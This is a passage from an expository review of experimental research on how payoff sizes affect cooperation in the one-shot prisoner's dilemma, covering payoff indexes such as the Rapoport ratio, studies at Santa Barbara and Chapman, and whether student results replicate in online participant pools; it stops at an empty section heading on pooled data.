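# How payoffs change cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and whether the results hold in online samples

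## The game and the measures of its payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Albert Tucker gave the game its name and its story. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells, and each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by confessing. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both receive a token sentence on a lesser charge.

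In experiments, money replaces prison terms. Two anonymous participants choose simultaneously between two options, usually with neutral labels such as A and B, and a table shows what each participant earns from each pair of choices. Flood and Dresher ran the first such experiment with two economists as the players (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017, *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*). The economists played each other 100 times, and most later research has also used repeated play, in which a person may cooperate now in the hope of cooperation later. In a one-shot game, the players meet only once, so neither reputation nor fear of retaliation gives them a reason to cooperate.

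Many people still cooperate. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) reports cooperation rates between 23 and 60 percent in four versions of the game. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports rates between 28 and 64 percent in eight versions. The versions differed only in the amounts of money at stake. Most of the evidence on the effect of these differences comes from university students. A growing share of experiments recruits people online, and how far the student results apply to them is an open question.

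### Why defection always pays more

Four payoffs describe the game. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **Row player defects** | T, S | P, P |

The four payoffs are the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the temptation to defect against a cooperator (T), the punishment for mutual defection (P) and the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating against a defector (S). The game is symmetric because both players face the same four amounts. It is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

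Suppose the payoffs in dollars are T = 10, R = 7, P = 4 and S = 1. If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 7 by cooperating and 10 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player earns 1 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. Defection strictly dominates cooperation because it earns the row player 3 dollars more whatever the column player does. The same reasoning applies to the column player, and if both follow it, they earn 4 dollars each instead of the 7 they would each earn if both cooperated.

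This argument requires only that T > R and P > S, however large or small the differences. If T rose from $10 to $1,000, or fell to $7.01, defection would still earn more against either choice. Players who care only about their own money should therefore defect in every one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and their cooperation rate would be zero at all payoffs. If the cooperation rate changes with the payoffs, at least some participants must be considering something besides their own earnings, or making mistakes whose frequency depends on the payoffs. For this reason, Gächter and colleagues treat the four numbers strictly as material payoffs and make no claim about the utility that participants attach to them.

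Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, whose 1965 book reported some of the first large experiments on the game, required that 2R > T + S in addition to the ranking of the payoffs. Under this efficiency condition, two cooperators earn more in total than a defector and a cooperator. In the example, mutual cooperation yields 14 dollars in total and a mixed pair yields 11. In repeated games, the condition stops two players from earning more by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating, as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) explain in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. In a one-shot game, it keeps the meaning of cooperation clear. If T were 14 and the other payoffs stayed the same, a mixed pair would earn 15 dollars and a cooperating pair 14, so someone who wanted the largest total would prefer that exactly one player defect. A low cooperation rate in that game would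 be hard to interpret as a lack of public spirit.

Embrey and colleagues mention a further restriction, (S + T)/2 > P, that most of the literature has overlooked. When it holds, a player who switches from defection to cooperation increases the combined payoff even if the other player defects. In the example, a single cooperator raises the total from 8 dollars to 11. Many games that count as standard prisoner's dilemmas do not meet this restriction.

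### Measures built from the four payoffs

The four payoffs can vary in many ways, so researchers have proposed numerous summary indexes to predict how much cooperation a game will produce. Stivers, Murphy and colleagues set out to classify these indexes in *A Taxonomy of Prisoner's Dilemma Indexes*. Three families matter most for one-shot experiments.

The best known measure comes from Rapoport (1967), in *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma*. The Rapoport ratio, or K-index, is

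(R − P)/(T − S).

The numerator is how much more each player receives when both cooperate than when both defect. The denominator is the difference between the best and worst payoffs a player can receive. The ratio lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when R is nearly as large as T and P is nearly as small as S, so a player gains little by defecting, whatever the other player does. It is close to 0 when mutual cooperation is hardly better than mutual defection. Researchers expect cooperation to rise with the ratio.

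Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, a pooled analysis of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants, separated the incentives that the Rapoport ratio combines. Her two main measures, and a third that she used as a control, are:

- RISK = (P − S)/P, the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating against a defector;
- TEMPT = (T − R)/T, the share of the temptation payoff that a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator;
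- EFF = (R − P)/R, the share of the reward that would disappear if both players defected instead of cooperating.

In a 2015 working paper of the same title, Mengel described temptation as "the percentage gain of unilaterally defecting against a cooperator". This wording is slightly loose, because TEMPT divides the gain by T, not R. For example, moving from 7 dollars to 10 is a gain of 43 percent, but TEMPT is 0.30. When no payoff is negative, TEMPT is below one half, because the efficiency condition, 2R > T + S, makes R more than half of T. RISK and EFF can take almost any value between 0 and 1.

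Economists who study repeated games use a third pair of measures, the normalised gain and the normalised loss:

g = (T − R)/(R − P) and l = (P − S)/(R − P).

The measures g and l come from rescaling the payoffs. Subtracting P from every payoff and then dividing by R − P sets the payoff for mutual defection, P, to 0 and the payoff for mutual cooperation, R, to 1. The temptation payoff becomes 1 + g and the sucker's payoff becomes −l, so two numbers describe the game instead of four. The gain g is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the loss l is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Both are in units of R − P, the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

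The Rapoport ratio follows directly from g and l. The distance from the worst payoff to the best consists of three steps, from S up to P, from P up to R and from R up to T:

T − S = (P − S) + (R − P) + (T − R).

Dividing both sides by R − P gives

(T − S)/(R − P) = l + 1 + g,

and inverting this gives

Rapoport ratio = 1/(1 + g + l).

Only the sum of g and l enters the formula, so raising g by 0.5 lowers the ratio exactly as much as raising l by 0.5. Anyone who predicts cooperation from the ratio alone therefore assumes that the temptation to exploit a cooperator and the fear of exploitation by a defector discourage cooperation equally. Experiments can test this assumption. Some researchers compare the two motives using "greed", (T − R)/(T − S), and "fear", (P − S)/(T − S). These are the gaps between the two highest and the two lowest payoffs, as shares of the full range from S to T, so greed,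 fear and the Rapoport ratio add up to 1.

Each payoff also affects a different set of measures. Raising T increases only TEMPT, and raising S lowers only RISK. Raising R lowers TEMPT and increases EFF, while raising P increases RISK and lowers EFF. An experiment that raises only R can therefore show that cooperation responds, but not whether participants responded to the smaller temptation or to the larger common gain.

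### Two games with the same ratio, and a show-up fee

In the game above, R is 7, P is 4, T is 10 and S is 1. Raising R to 9 and P to 6 while keeping T and S the same gives a second game. Both games satisfy the payoff ranking and the efficiency condition, and both have a Rapoport ratio of 3/9, or one third. The third line of the table adds 10 dollars to every payoff of the first game.

| T, R, P, S | Rapoport ratio | TEMPT | RISK | EFF | g | l |
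|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 4, 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10, 9, 6, 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 20, 17, 14, 11 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the game with a reward of 7, a player earns 3 dollars more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. With a reward of 9, a player gains only 1 dollar by exploiting a cooperator but gives up 5 dollars by cooperating with a defector.

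A simple model shows why people might treat the two games differently. It assumes that a person adds some fraction, a, of the other's payoff to their own, an idea Charness and colleagues trace to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. Cooperating with a cooperator costs a player T − R and gives the partner R − S, so it is worthwhile when a exceeds (T − R)/(R − S). Cooperating with a defector costs P − S and gives the partner T − P, so it is worthwhile when a exceeds (P − S)/(T − P). In the game with a reward of 7, both thresholds equal 0.5, so a player who values the partner's dollar at 60 cents cooperates whatever they expect the partner to do, and one who values it at 30 cents always defects.

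With a reward of 9, the thresholds are 0.125 and 1.25. Both of these people now cooperate if they are confident that the partner will, and both defect if they expect defection. Helping a defector requires valuing the defector's dollar above one's own, because a lone cooperator reduces the combined payoff from 12 dollars to 11, so the game fails the condition that Embrey and colleagues mention. Which of the two games produces more cooperation therefore depends on how altruistic the participants are and what they believe about each other, and the Rapoport ratio measures neither. Gächter and colleagues cite several studies in which games with equal ratios produced different cooperation rates.

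Laboratories usually pay participants a fixed fee for turning up, and it is not obvious whether that fee belongs in the payoffs. The last line of the table adds 10 dollars to every payoff. This leaves the ratio, g and l unchanged, because each is one difference between payoffs divided by another, and the constant cancels. RISK falls from 0.75 to 0.21, because the 3 dollars a player loses by cooperating with a defector is now divided by 14 dollars instead of 4. RISK is undefined in the rescaled table of g and l, where P is 0. Multiplying every payoff by the same number, as when an experimenter converts points into money, changes none of the measures.

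Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers and found no significant relation between cooperation and the constants that researchers had added to the normalised payoffs or multiplied them by. Most of their data came from repeated games, so the result is only indirect evidence about one-shot play, but it favours measures that do not change when a constant is added. Gächter and colleagues also suggest normalised measures for comparing studies that paid different fees. Within one study with a single fee, this problem does not arise, and RISK, TEMPT and EFF have the advantage that each depends on only two payoffs, whereas g and l both change whenever R or P does.

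### One game or several per person

One of the two ways to vary the payoffs is a within-subject design, in which each participant plays several games with different payoffs. Because the experimenter compares choices by the same person, stable differences in temperament do not affect the comparison, and a modest sample is enough. The experimenter can also count how many people change their choice from one game to the next.

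The drawback is that participants see the payoffs change. They may learn from playing. They may suspect that the experimenter expects a different choice when the payoffs differ, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. Or they may notice a difference they would have overlooked in a single game. To limit learning, careful experimenters withhold all results until after the last choice. They also commonly pay for only one game, drawn at random at the end. Charness and colleagues are wary of this method because it makes payment for each choice uncertain and may lead to different choices than certain payment would.

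In a between-subject design, each participant plays one game, and the experimenter compares groups. This is the purest form of one-shot play, because each participant makes only one decision. It requires far more people than a within-subject design. Gächter and colleagues planned for 200 participants in each of eight games, or 1,600 in all. Because participants see only one set of payoffs, they cannot react to the contrast between games, and their response to the payoffs may be smaller for that reason alone. A difference between a within-subject study of students and a between-subject study of online workers could therefore come from the design as easily as from the people.

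### Who takes part

In *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, Rigotti, Wilson and Gupta used five participant pools that together cover most current practice. Laboratory students are undergraduates who come to a supervised room at a fixed time. Zoom students come from the same undergraduate population but take part by video call, so comparing them with the laboratory students isolates the effect of the setting. Mechanical Turk is Amazon's online labour market, which researchers have long used to recruit participants for short paid tasks. The CloudResearch approved list is a subset of Mechanical Turk workers that the company CloudResearch selects for attention and data quality, using an undisclosed procedure. Prolific is an online panel built for research, with vetted members and minimum pay.

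The laboratory and online pools differ in pay as well as in age and background. Rigotti and colleagues paid their laboratory students a fixed 6 dollars on top of any earnings from the games, and paid online participants much less, in line with what those participants normally receive. Measures of the payoffs that change when a fixed fee is added are therefore awkward for comparing the two pools.

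### Three meanings of replication

A laboratory result can "replicate" online in three senses. The cooperation rate in a given game may be the same among students and online participants. The games may rank in the same order by cooperation rate in both pools. Or the payoff response may be the same size, meaning that a given change in payoffs changes the cooperation rate by the same number of percentage points in both pools.

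Suppose that 30 percent of students cooperate in a game with a low Rapoport ratio and 50 percent in a game with a high one. In an online pool with rates of 50 and 70 percent, cooperation is much higher, but the games rank in the same order and the response to the ratio is also 20 percentage points. In a second pool with rates of 39 and 41 percent, average cooperation matches the students' and the games rank in the same order, but the response is only 2 points. The second pool is a better substitute for students for estimating average cooperation, but it is of little use for studying how incentives affect behaviour.

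In real data, too, experiments can produce different levels of cooperation but similar treatment effects. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found in 1978 that first-round cooperation in a repeated game rose from 19 to 36 percent when they increased the chance of a further round from about 10 to about 90 percent. Dal Bó and Fréchette used newer experiments to estimate the corresponding rates for inexperienced players in the same game, which were 49 and 62 percent. The increases are similar, at 17 and about 13 percentage points, although the levels are far apart. The levels may differ because Roth and Murnighan's participants played against a computer program and only the best player won a prize. Charness and colleagues point to comparable evidence that the strategy method, in which participants state in advance what they would do in each possible situation, may preserve the effects of a treatment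 but not the level of cooperation.

Inattentive participants, whose choices do not depend on the payoffs, affect the three kinds of replication differently. If a share q of a pool chooses at random and the rest cooperate at rate c, the observed rate is (1 − q)c + q/2. For example, if 40 percent of an online pool choose at random and the others behave exactly like the students who cooperated at 30 and 50 percent, the observed rates are 38 and 50 percent. Average cooperation rises from 40 to 44 percent solely because of the random choices. The games keep the same order, but the payoff response shrinks from 20 to 12 percentage points.

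## One decision per person: raising the reward for mutual cooperation

Charness and colleagues had each participant make one choice in one prisoner's dilemma, and only the reward for mutual cooperation differed between games. The 348 students took part in 12 classroom sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in groups of 22 to 34.

In every session, the temptation payoff (T) was 7 dollars, the punishment (P) was 2 and the sucker's payoff (S) was 1. The reward (R) was 3, 4, 5 or 6 dollars, with three sessions for each amount. The experimenters drew the payoff table on the board, read the instructions aloud and talked through each possible outcome. Participants then chose A (cooperate) or B (defect), and the experimenters paired them anonymously and at random with someone else in the room. Everyone received the money from that one choice, plus 4 dollars for arriving on time.

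| R (dollars) | Participants | Cooperators | Cooperation rate | Rapoport ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 19 | 23% | 0.167 |
| 4 | 98 | 33 | 34% | 0.333 |
| 5 | 83 | 42 | 51% | 0.500 |
| 6 | 86 | 52 | 60% | 0.667 |

Cooperation rose by 37 percentage points from the lowest reward to the highest, or about 12 points per dollar, and chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large. It is less certain how much of the rise came at each step. Only the 17-point rise from R = 4 to R = 5 is significant in a two-tailed test (p = 0.02). The other two steps are about 10 points each, with p-values of 0.13 and 0.20. Charness and colleagues count both as significant at the 10 percent level because they used one-tailed tests, which consider only increases. The 95 percent confidence interval for the step from R = 3 to R = 4 runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 23.

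Mistakes probably don't explain most of this cooperation. Even if selfish players sometimes err, they should defect at least half the time, as long as they choose the better-paying option more often than the worse one. At R = 6, 60 percent cooperated, although with 86 participants this is only just distinguishable from one half. Cooperation was also higher among players with better scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Among the 308 who reported a score, each extra 100 points was associated with a cooperation rate 2.7 percentage points higher, after controlling for what they expected others to do. If people cooperated because they misread the table, players with higher scores should have cooperated less.

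### A curve through four points

Rigotti and colleagues later used these data to predict cooperation in other games. They fitted a logit curve, an S-shaped function that keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 1, with the Rapoport ratio as the only predictor:

Coop = 1/(1 + 5.66 × exp(−3.32 × ratio)).

At a ratio of 0.50, the predicted cooperation rate is 1/(1 + 5.66 × exp(−1.66)), or 48 percent. At a ratio of 0.71, the exponential term falls from 0.190 to 0.095, and the predicted rate rises to 65 percent. Rigotti and colleagues used this difference of 17 percentage points as their benchmark for both students and online participants. A 2021 version of their paper reports a difference of 14 points, although the same curve, printed in a footnote, gives 17.

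The curve comes within 2.5 percentage points of all four observed rates, but it has two adjustable parameters and was fitted to only those four rates. It is also based on 348 choices, so the 95 percent interval for the predicted 17-point difference is wide, from roughly 11 to 23 points. An experiment that found a rise of 12 points between the same two ratios would be consistent with the Santa Barbara results.

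The close fit also does not support the Rapoport ratio over other measures. T, P and S were the same in all four games, so the ratio is (R − 2)/6, and a curve with R itself as the predictor would fit exactly as well. Applying the curve to games with other values of T, P and S requires assuming that games with equal ratios produce equal cooperation, which these four games cannot test.

Charness and colleagues compared their results with those of a repeated-play experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette published in 2011, which used different payoffs. T was 50, P was 25, S was 12, and R was 32, 40 or 48, giving ratios of 0.18, 0.39 and 0.61. Cooperation was 20, 59 and 76 percent when each round had a three-in-four chance of leading to another, and 10, 18 and 35 percent when the chance was one in two. Charness and colleagues averaged the two sets of rates and found that the ratio accounted for nearly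 all the variation across both experiments. They concluded that it predicts cooperation in both one-shot and repeated games. This conclusion depends heavily on the averaging. At a ratio of 0.61, cooperation was either 76 or 35 percent depending on the chance of another round, and there is no obvious reason why the midpoint should correspond to a game that people play once.

### What else changes when the reward rises

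For each of the four games, the table shows the measures from the previous section, followed by a pair's combined earnings when both players cooperate and when only one does.

| R | TEMPT | RISK | EFF | Both cooperate | One cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 | $6 | $8 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $8 | $8 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.60 | $10 | $8 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.67 | $12 | $8 |

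The extra money from exploiting a cooperator shrank from 4 dollars to 1, while the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection grew from 1 dollar each to 4. Gächter and colleagues point out that the experiment cannot separate the effects of TEMPT and EFF, because TEMPT falls and EFF rises at every step.

Charness and colleagues list several explanations that all predict more cooperation at higher R in these games: altruism, reciprocity, concern for the total payoff, concern for the lowest payoff, and habits carried over from repeated dealings in daily life. The paper's title attributes the effect to social surplus, the players' combined earnings, but the design does not separate surplus from the other explanations.

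A further difficulty, shown in the last two columns of the table, is that the largest of the three increases in cooperation, from 34 to 51 percent, occurs where mutual cooperation first gives the pair the highest combined payoff. The efficiency condition requires 2R to exceed T + S, which is 8 dollars in all four games. The game with R = 3 fails this condition, because one player's defection raises a cooperating pair's total from 6 dollars to 8. At R = 4, the two sides are equal.

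Some participants may therefore have been responding to a change in which outcome was best for the pair. If the cooperation rate had only two levels, one for the two games that fail the efficiency condition and one for the two that meet it, the best estimates would be 29 percent (52 of 179 participants) and 56 percent (94 of 169). The differences within each pair of games could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The smooth curve fits better, but 348 choices are too few to rule out a single jump. Only one comparison, between R = 5 and R = 6, involves two games that both meet the condition, and it is one of the two weak ones.

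### What participants expected of each other

After participants had chosen, the experimenters asked them, without warning, what percentage of the people in the session had cooperated. A guess within five percentage points earned $3. In separate sessions, another 199 people read the instructions for one of the games and guessed the cooperation rate without playing.

| R | Actual rate | All players' guess | Cooperators' guess | Defectors' guess | Non-players' guess |
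|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 32% | 47% | 28% | 46% |
| 4 | 34% | 43% | 59% | 35% | 53% |
| 5 | 51% | 48% | 65% | 30% | 56% |
| 6 | 60% | 58% | 68% | 43% | 63% |

Players expected more cooperation when the reward was higher, although their guesses varied less than actual behaviour did. Cooperators expected far more cooperation than defectors did in every game. Of the 24 players who guessed that fewer than 10 percent had cooperated, one had cooperated, while all 12 who guessed 90 percent or more had done so.

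The regressions don't establish that a higher reward increases cooperation by making people expect others to cooperate, because players guessed what others would do after making their own choice. Each extra dollar of reward raises cooperation by about 12 points when the regression includes nothing else, but by only 3 or 4 points once it includes each player's guess. Expectations could explain that drop, but it could also occur if a higher reward leads people to cooperate and having cooperated leads them to think better of others. In that case, including the guess removes part of the reward's direct effect.

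The 199 non-players had no choice of their own to justify, but their guesses about cooperation still rose by 17 points between the lowest and the highest reward. People evidently expect higher rewards to produce more cooperation even when they have not played. Among players, each extra dollar raised the guess by almost 5 points, after allowing for whether the player had cooperated. However, non-players judged the level of cooperation poorly, expecting twice as much as there was at R = 3.

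None of this shows that beliefs cause choices. Non-players may have asked themselves what they would do and assumed that others were similar. Among players, generosity may lead a person both to cooperate and to assume that others are generous, without either the belief or the choice causing the other. Charness and colleagues say they report only correlations, and they suspect that influence runs both ways. They cite an experiment in which Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker found that beliefs causally affect actions, but it used a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another.

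The altruism model from the previous section shows why the link between beliefs and choices needs explaining at all. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, extended that model to players who are unsure what their partner will do. Let q be the probability that a player assigns to the partner's cooperation. Cooperating has an expected cost to the player of q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S) and an expected benefit to the partner of q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P). A player who values the partner's dollar at a fraction a of their own should cooperate when

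a > [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)].

In the Santa Barbara games, a player who is certain the partner will defect (q = 0) needs an a of only 0.2 to cooperate, because giving up 1 dollar gives the partner 5. A player who is certain the partner will cooperate (q = 1) needs an a of 2 when R = 3, 1 when R = 4 and 0.5 when R = 5, because exploiting a cooperator gains 4, 3 or 2 dollars in these games, while defecting against a defector gains only 1. So when R is 3, 4 or 5, players who expect cooperation should cooperate less than equally altruistic players who expect defection. When R = 6, the threshold is 0.2 whatever the player believes, so beliefs should make no difference.

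But participants who expected more cooperation from others cooperated more themselves in every game. Even at R = 6, where beliefs should not matter, cooperators expected 68 percent of the others to cooperate, while defectors expected 43 percent. A fixed level of altruism, with choices guided by beliefs, therefore cannot explain the data. Either many people want to cooperate specifically with those who cooperate, as in economist Matthew Rabin's 1993 model of reciprocity, or participants' guesses about others partly reflect their own choices and character.

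### Unequal rewards: the Chapman University follow-up

Schneider and Shields (2022) investigated why people cooperate more when the reward for mutual cooperation is higher. Their paper, *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, appeared in the *Journal of Behavioral Finance*. The participants were 150 undergraduates at a private Californian university. They took part in groups of 12 or 14, seated in separate cubicles, and earned an average of 22 dollars.

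In four games, the experimenters kept T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1 and varied the reward for mutual cooperation. Both players received the same reward in three of these games, at 3, 4 or 6 dollars each. In the fourth, one player received 4 dollars and the other 6. Two more games were the equal 4-dollar game and the unequal game with all payoffs multiplied by five. Everyone played all six games, which appeared together on one screen, and learned no results until the end. A random draw then determined which game counted for payment. In the unequal games, half the participants always had the smaller reward and the other half the larger.

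If a player's reward for mutual cooperation stays at 4 dollars while the partner's rises from 4 to 6, someone who cares about the total should cooperate more, because mutual cooperation now produces 10 dollars instead of 8. Someone who cares about the worse-off player should not react, because the lower reward is still 4. Someone who dislikes inequality should cooperate less. In the original experiment, where the two players' rewards were equal, all three motives predicted the same increase in cooperation.

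Schneider and Shields also had participants play a version of each game in which one player chose after seeing the other's choice. Participants stated what they would do as second mover if the first mover cooperated and if they defected. The table gives cooperation rates when both players chose at the same time and when the partner had already cooperated. Each row covers 75 people.

| Group | Own reward, partner's reward | Simultaneous choice | Partner has cooperated |
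|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller reward in unequal games | $4, $4 | 37% | 37% |
| Smaller reward in unequal games | $4, $6 | 24% | 35% |
| Larger reward in unequal games | $4, $4 | 35% | 40% |
| Larger reward in unequal games | $6, $4 | 36% | 57% |
| Larger reward in unequal games | $6, $6 | 51% | 57% |

When players chose simultaneously, raising only the partner's reward from 4 to 6 dollars reduced cooperation from 37 to 24 percent (p < 0.01). Only a dislike of inequality predicts this drop. Players whose own reward was 6 dollars and whose partner's was 4 cooperated no more than when both rewards were 4, even though defecting against a cooperator now gained them 1 dollar instead of 3 and the joint gain from cooperating was larger. Concern for the total payoff and concern for the worse-off player both predict more cooperation in this case. Schneider and Shields conclude that inequality, rather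 than total surplus, is the main influence on cooperation, at least when players choose simultaneously.

The second movers' choices weaken this conclusion. If less favoured players disliked getting 4 dollars when the partner got 6, they should have disliked it most when the partner had already cooperated, because their own cooperation would then make that outcome certain. Yet their cooperation rate was 35 percent, close to the 37 percent when the rewards were equal. Favoured second movers cooperated 57 percent of the time whether the partner received 4 dollars or 6. The effect of inequality was also much smaller at higher stakes. When all payoffs were five times as large, inequality lowered the less favoured players' rate of simultaneous cooperation only from 31 to 28 percent.

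Unequal rewards may make mutual cooperation seem less likely. Favoured players expected less cooperation from their partners in the unequal game (52 percent) than when both rewards were 4 dollars (58 percent). This could explain why they were reluctant to cooperate until they knew that their partner had. It doesn't explain the behaviour of the less favoured players well, because their expectations fell by only 3 percentage points while their cooperation fell by 13.

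Schneider and Shields also estimated how well each motive fits all the choices. Among models in which everyone shares one motive, dislike of inequality fits best, with a log-likelihood of −1,102 (values closer to zero are better). Concern for the worse-off player fits almost as well, at −1,121, and concern for the total fits far worse, at −1,399. Models that mix several types of people fit better than any of these. A mixture of 16 percent selfish players, 40 percent who dislike inequality and 44 percent who care about the worse-off player has a log-likelihood of −974, and adding a fourth type who cares about the total improves it only to −973. These estimates are evidence against concern for the total as the explanation for the Santa Barbara results, but they do not single out dislike of inequality as the explanation instead.

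The three games with equal rewards repeat part of the original experiment. Averaged over both groups, cooperation was 29, 36 and 50 percent at rewards of 3, 4 and 6 dollars, compared with 23, 34 and 60 percent in Santa Barbara. Cooperation rose with the reward in both studies, but by 21 points here and 37 in Santa Barbara. The response to payoffs was smaller here even though participants saw all the games side by side, and the usual worry about within-subject designs is that this makes the response larger. However, the two studies also differed in their students and in how they paid them.

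The follow-up also provides better evidence on beliefs. Between the 3-dollar and 6-dollar games, participants' average estimate of how many others had cooperated rose by less than 3 points, from 52 to 55 percent, while cooperation rose by 21 points. Most of the increase in cooperation therefore cannot have come from greater optimism about others. Among second movers who knew that their partner had cooperated, the cooperation rate still rose from 30 percent at a reward of 3 dollars to 57 percent at 6 dollars, so a higher reward also affects choices directly.

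The partner's choice also matters a great deal. In the same three games, only 4 to 6 percent of second movers cooperated after a defection, although cooperating would have cost them 1 dollar and given the partner 5. Fixed altruism cannot explain this, because anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator in these games should also cooperate with a defector. Many participants evidently cooperated on condition that the other person did. The size of the gap may partly reflect the procedure, since participants answered for both cases and could easily see the contrast. Second movers also respond to a favour they have already received, whereas players in a simultaneous game can only hope for one.

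## Which payoff feature matters: laboratory series and pooled data

The Santa Barbara and Chapman experiments raised the reward for mutual cooperation, which both lowers TEMPT and increases EFF. Other researchers have changed the other payoffs, and comparing their results narrows down what participants respond to. In most of these experiments, each person played a series of games.

### Changing the other payoffs

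In Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016), *When is the Risk of Cooperation Worth Taking?*, each participant played 11 one-shot games that differed only in P, the payoff for mutual defection, without learning the results between games. According to a review by Gächter and colleagues, cooperation fell as P rose. Because a higher P both raises RISK and lowers EFF, the experiment cannot show which of the two changes discouraged cooperation.

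Temptation cannot fully explain the results of the 11-game experiment, because TEMPT was the same in every game. Nor can RISK fully explain the Santa Barbara results, because it stayed at 0.50 while cooperation rose from 23 to 60 percent. EFF is the only one of Mengel's three measures that changed in both experiments. People who responded to EFF alone could have produced both results, but so could people who responded to RISK and TEMPT and ignored EFF.

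In *Cooperation in PD Games*, Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001) held EFF constant while varying TEMPT and RISK separately. They kept R and P the same and combined high and low values of T and S to make four games. Cooperation still varied, so EFF cannot be the whole explanation either. Greed, (T − R)/(T − S), had a larger effect than fear, (P − S)/(T − S).

Greed and fear share a denominator, which complicates this comparison. In a game with T = 10, R = 7, P = 4 and S = 1, both measures equal 0.33. If T falls to 8, greed falls to 0.14 but fear rises to 0.43, even though cooperating with a defector still costs 3 dollars. Because changing T changes both measures, their effects are not simply the effects of the two amounts of money.

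Schmidt and colleagues (2001), in *Dilemma Games*, avoided this problem by keeping T and S constant and varying R and P across six games. Greed and fear had effects of similar size, as assumed in the Rapoport ratio. Ahn and colleagues' finding that greed matters more contradicts that assumption.

The two results may still be compatible. Lowering R by a dollar raises temptation by a dollar, and raising P by a dollar raises the loss from cooperating with a defector by a dollar. Both changes also shrink the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, by a dollar. Suppose each extra dollar of temptation lowers cooperation by 4 percentage points, each extra dollar of loss lowers it by 1 point, and each extra dollar of R − P raises it by 10. In the experiment that varies R and P, the two changes would lower cooperation by 14 and 11 points, which are hard to tell apart. In the experiment that varies T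 and S, R − P is constant, so the effects would be 4 points and 1 point. A strong response to R − P could therefore make a real difference between greed and fear hard to detect.

### Feedback between games

Vlaev and Chater (2006) varied the Rapoport ratio itself. Like Ahn and colleagues and Schmidt and colleagues, they matched participants with randomly changing partners and told them the result of each game before the next. Changing partners removes the strategic reason to cooperate, but participants can still learn from earlier games, so someone whose partner has just defected may expect the next one to defect as well. Gächter and colleagues note that all three studies reported significant effects of feedback.

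In the experiment by Ahn and colleagues, some participants had previously played coordination games, in which both players do best by making matching choices. Those who had reached the best outcome for both players were more likely to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemmas. In a working paper on repeated games, Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (1999) reported that cooperation was low overall and declined with repetition, but was higher when cooperators had more to gain.

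This kind of decline can distort the measured response to payoffs. It hides part of the Rapoport ratio's effect if everyone plays the games in order of increasing ratio, and exaggerates the effect if everyone plays them in the opposite order. Varying the order between participants balances this out, but a bad experience in a low-ratio game could still lower cooperation in the next game, which would make the games look more alike than they are. Only the first choice in such a series is fully one-shot. Engel and Zhurakhovska's participants had no results to learn from, although they could easily see that one number kept changing.

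### Games with the same ratio

Vlaev and Chater found that cooperation increased with the Rapoport ratio, as it did in Santa Barbara, which supports using the ratio as a rough guide. However, Moisan and colleagues (2018) found different cooperation rates in games with the same ratio, which suggests that the ratio doesn't capture everything that matters about the payoffs.

Their finding limits how well any single-number formula can predict cooperation. The curve that Rigotti and colleagues fitted to the Santa Barbara data gives one cooperation rate for each ratio, so if two games share a ratio but differ in cooperation, the curve must be wrong about at least one of them. It can also put games in the wrong order. Near the middle of the curve, raising the ratio by 0.1 raises predicted cooperation by about 8 percentage points. If two games with a ratio of 0.5 can differ by 15 points for other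 reasons, players may well cooperate more in one of them than in a game with a ratio of 0.6. The ratio would then be reliable only for ranking games whose ratios are far apart.

Participants may also disagree about which games favour cooperation. Au and colleagues (2012) and Ng and Au (2016) measured the riskiness of cooperating as

(R − S)/[(R − S) + (T − P)].

R − S is the difference between the two amounts a cooperator might earn, and T − P is the same difference for a defector. In four experiments with 16 to 28 games each and no feedback until the end, risk-averse participants cooperated more in the less risky games, and risk-seeking participants cooperated more in the riskier ones. This measure of riskiness is largely unrelated to Mengel's RISK. In the Santa Barbara games, it rises from 0.29 to 0.50 as the reward rises from $3 to $6, while RISK does not change. Gächter and colleagues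 object that riskiness also rises when T falls or R rises, so risk-seeking participants may simply have been responding to a smaller temptation or a larger common gain.

### Mengel's pooled data

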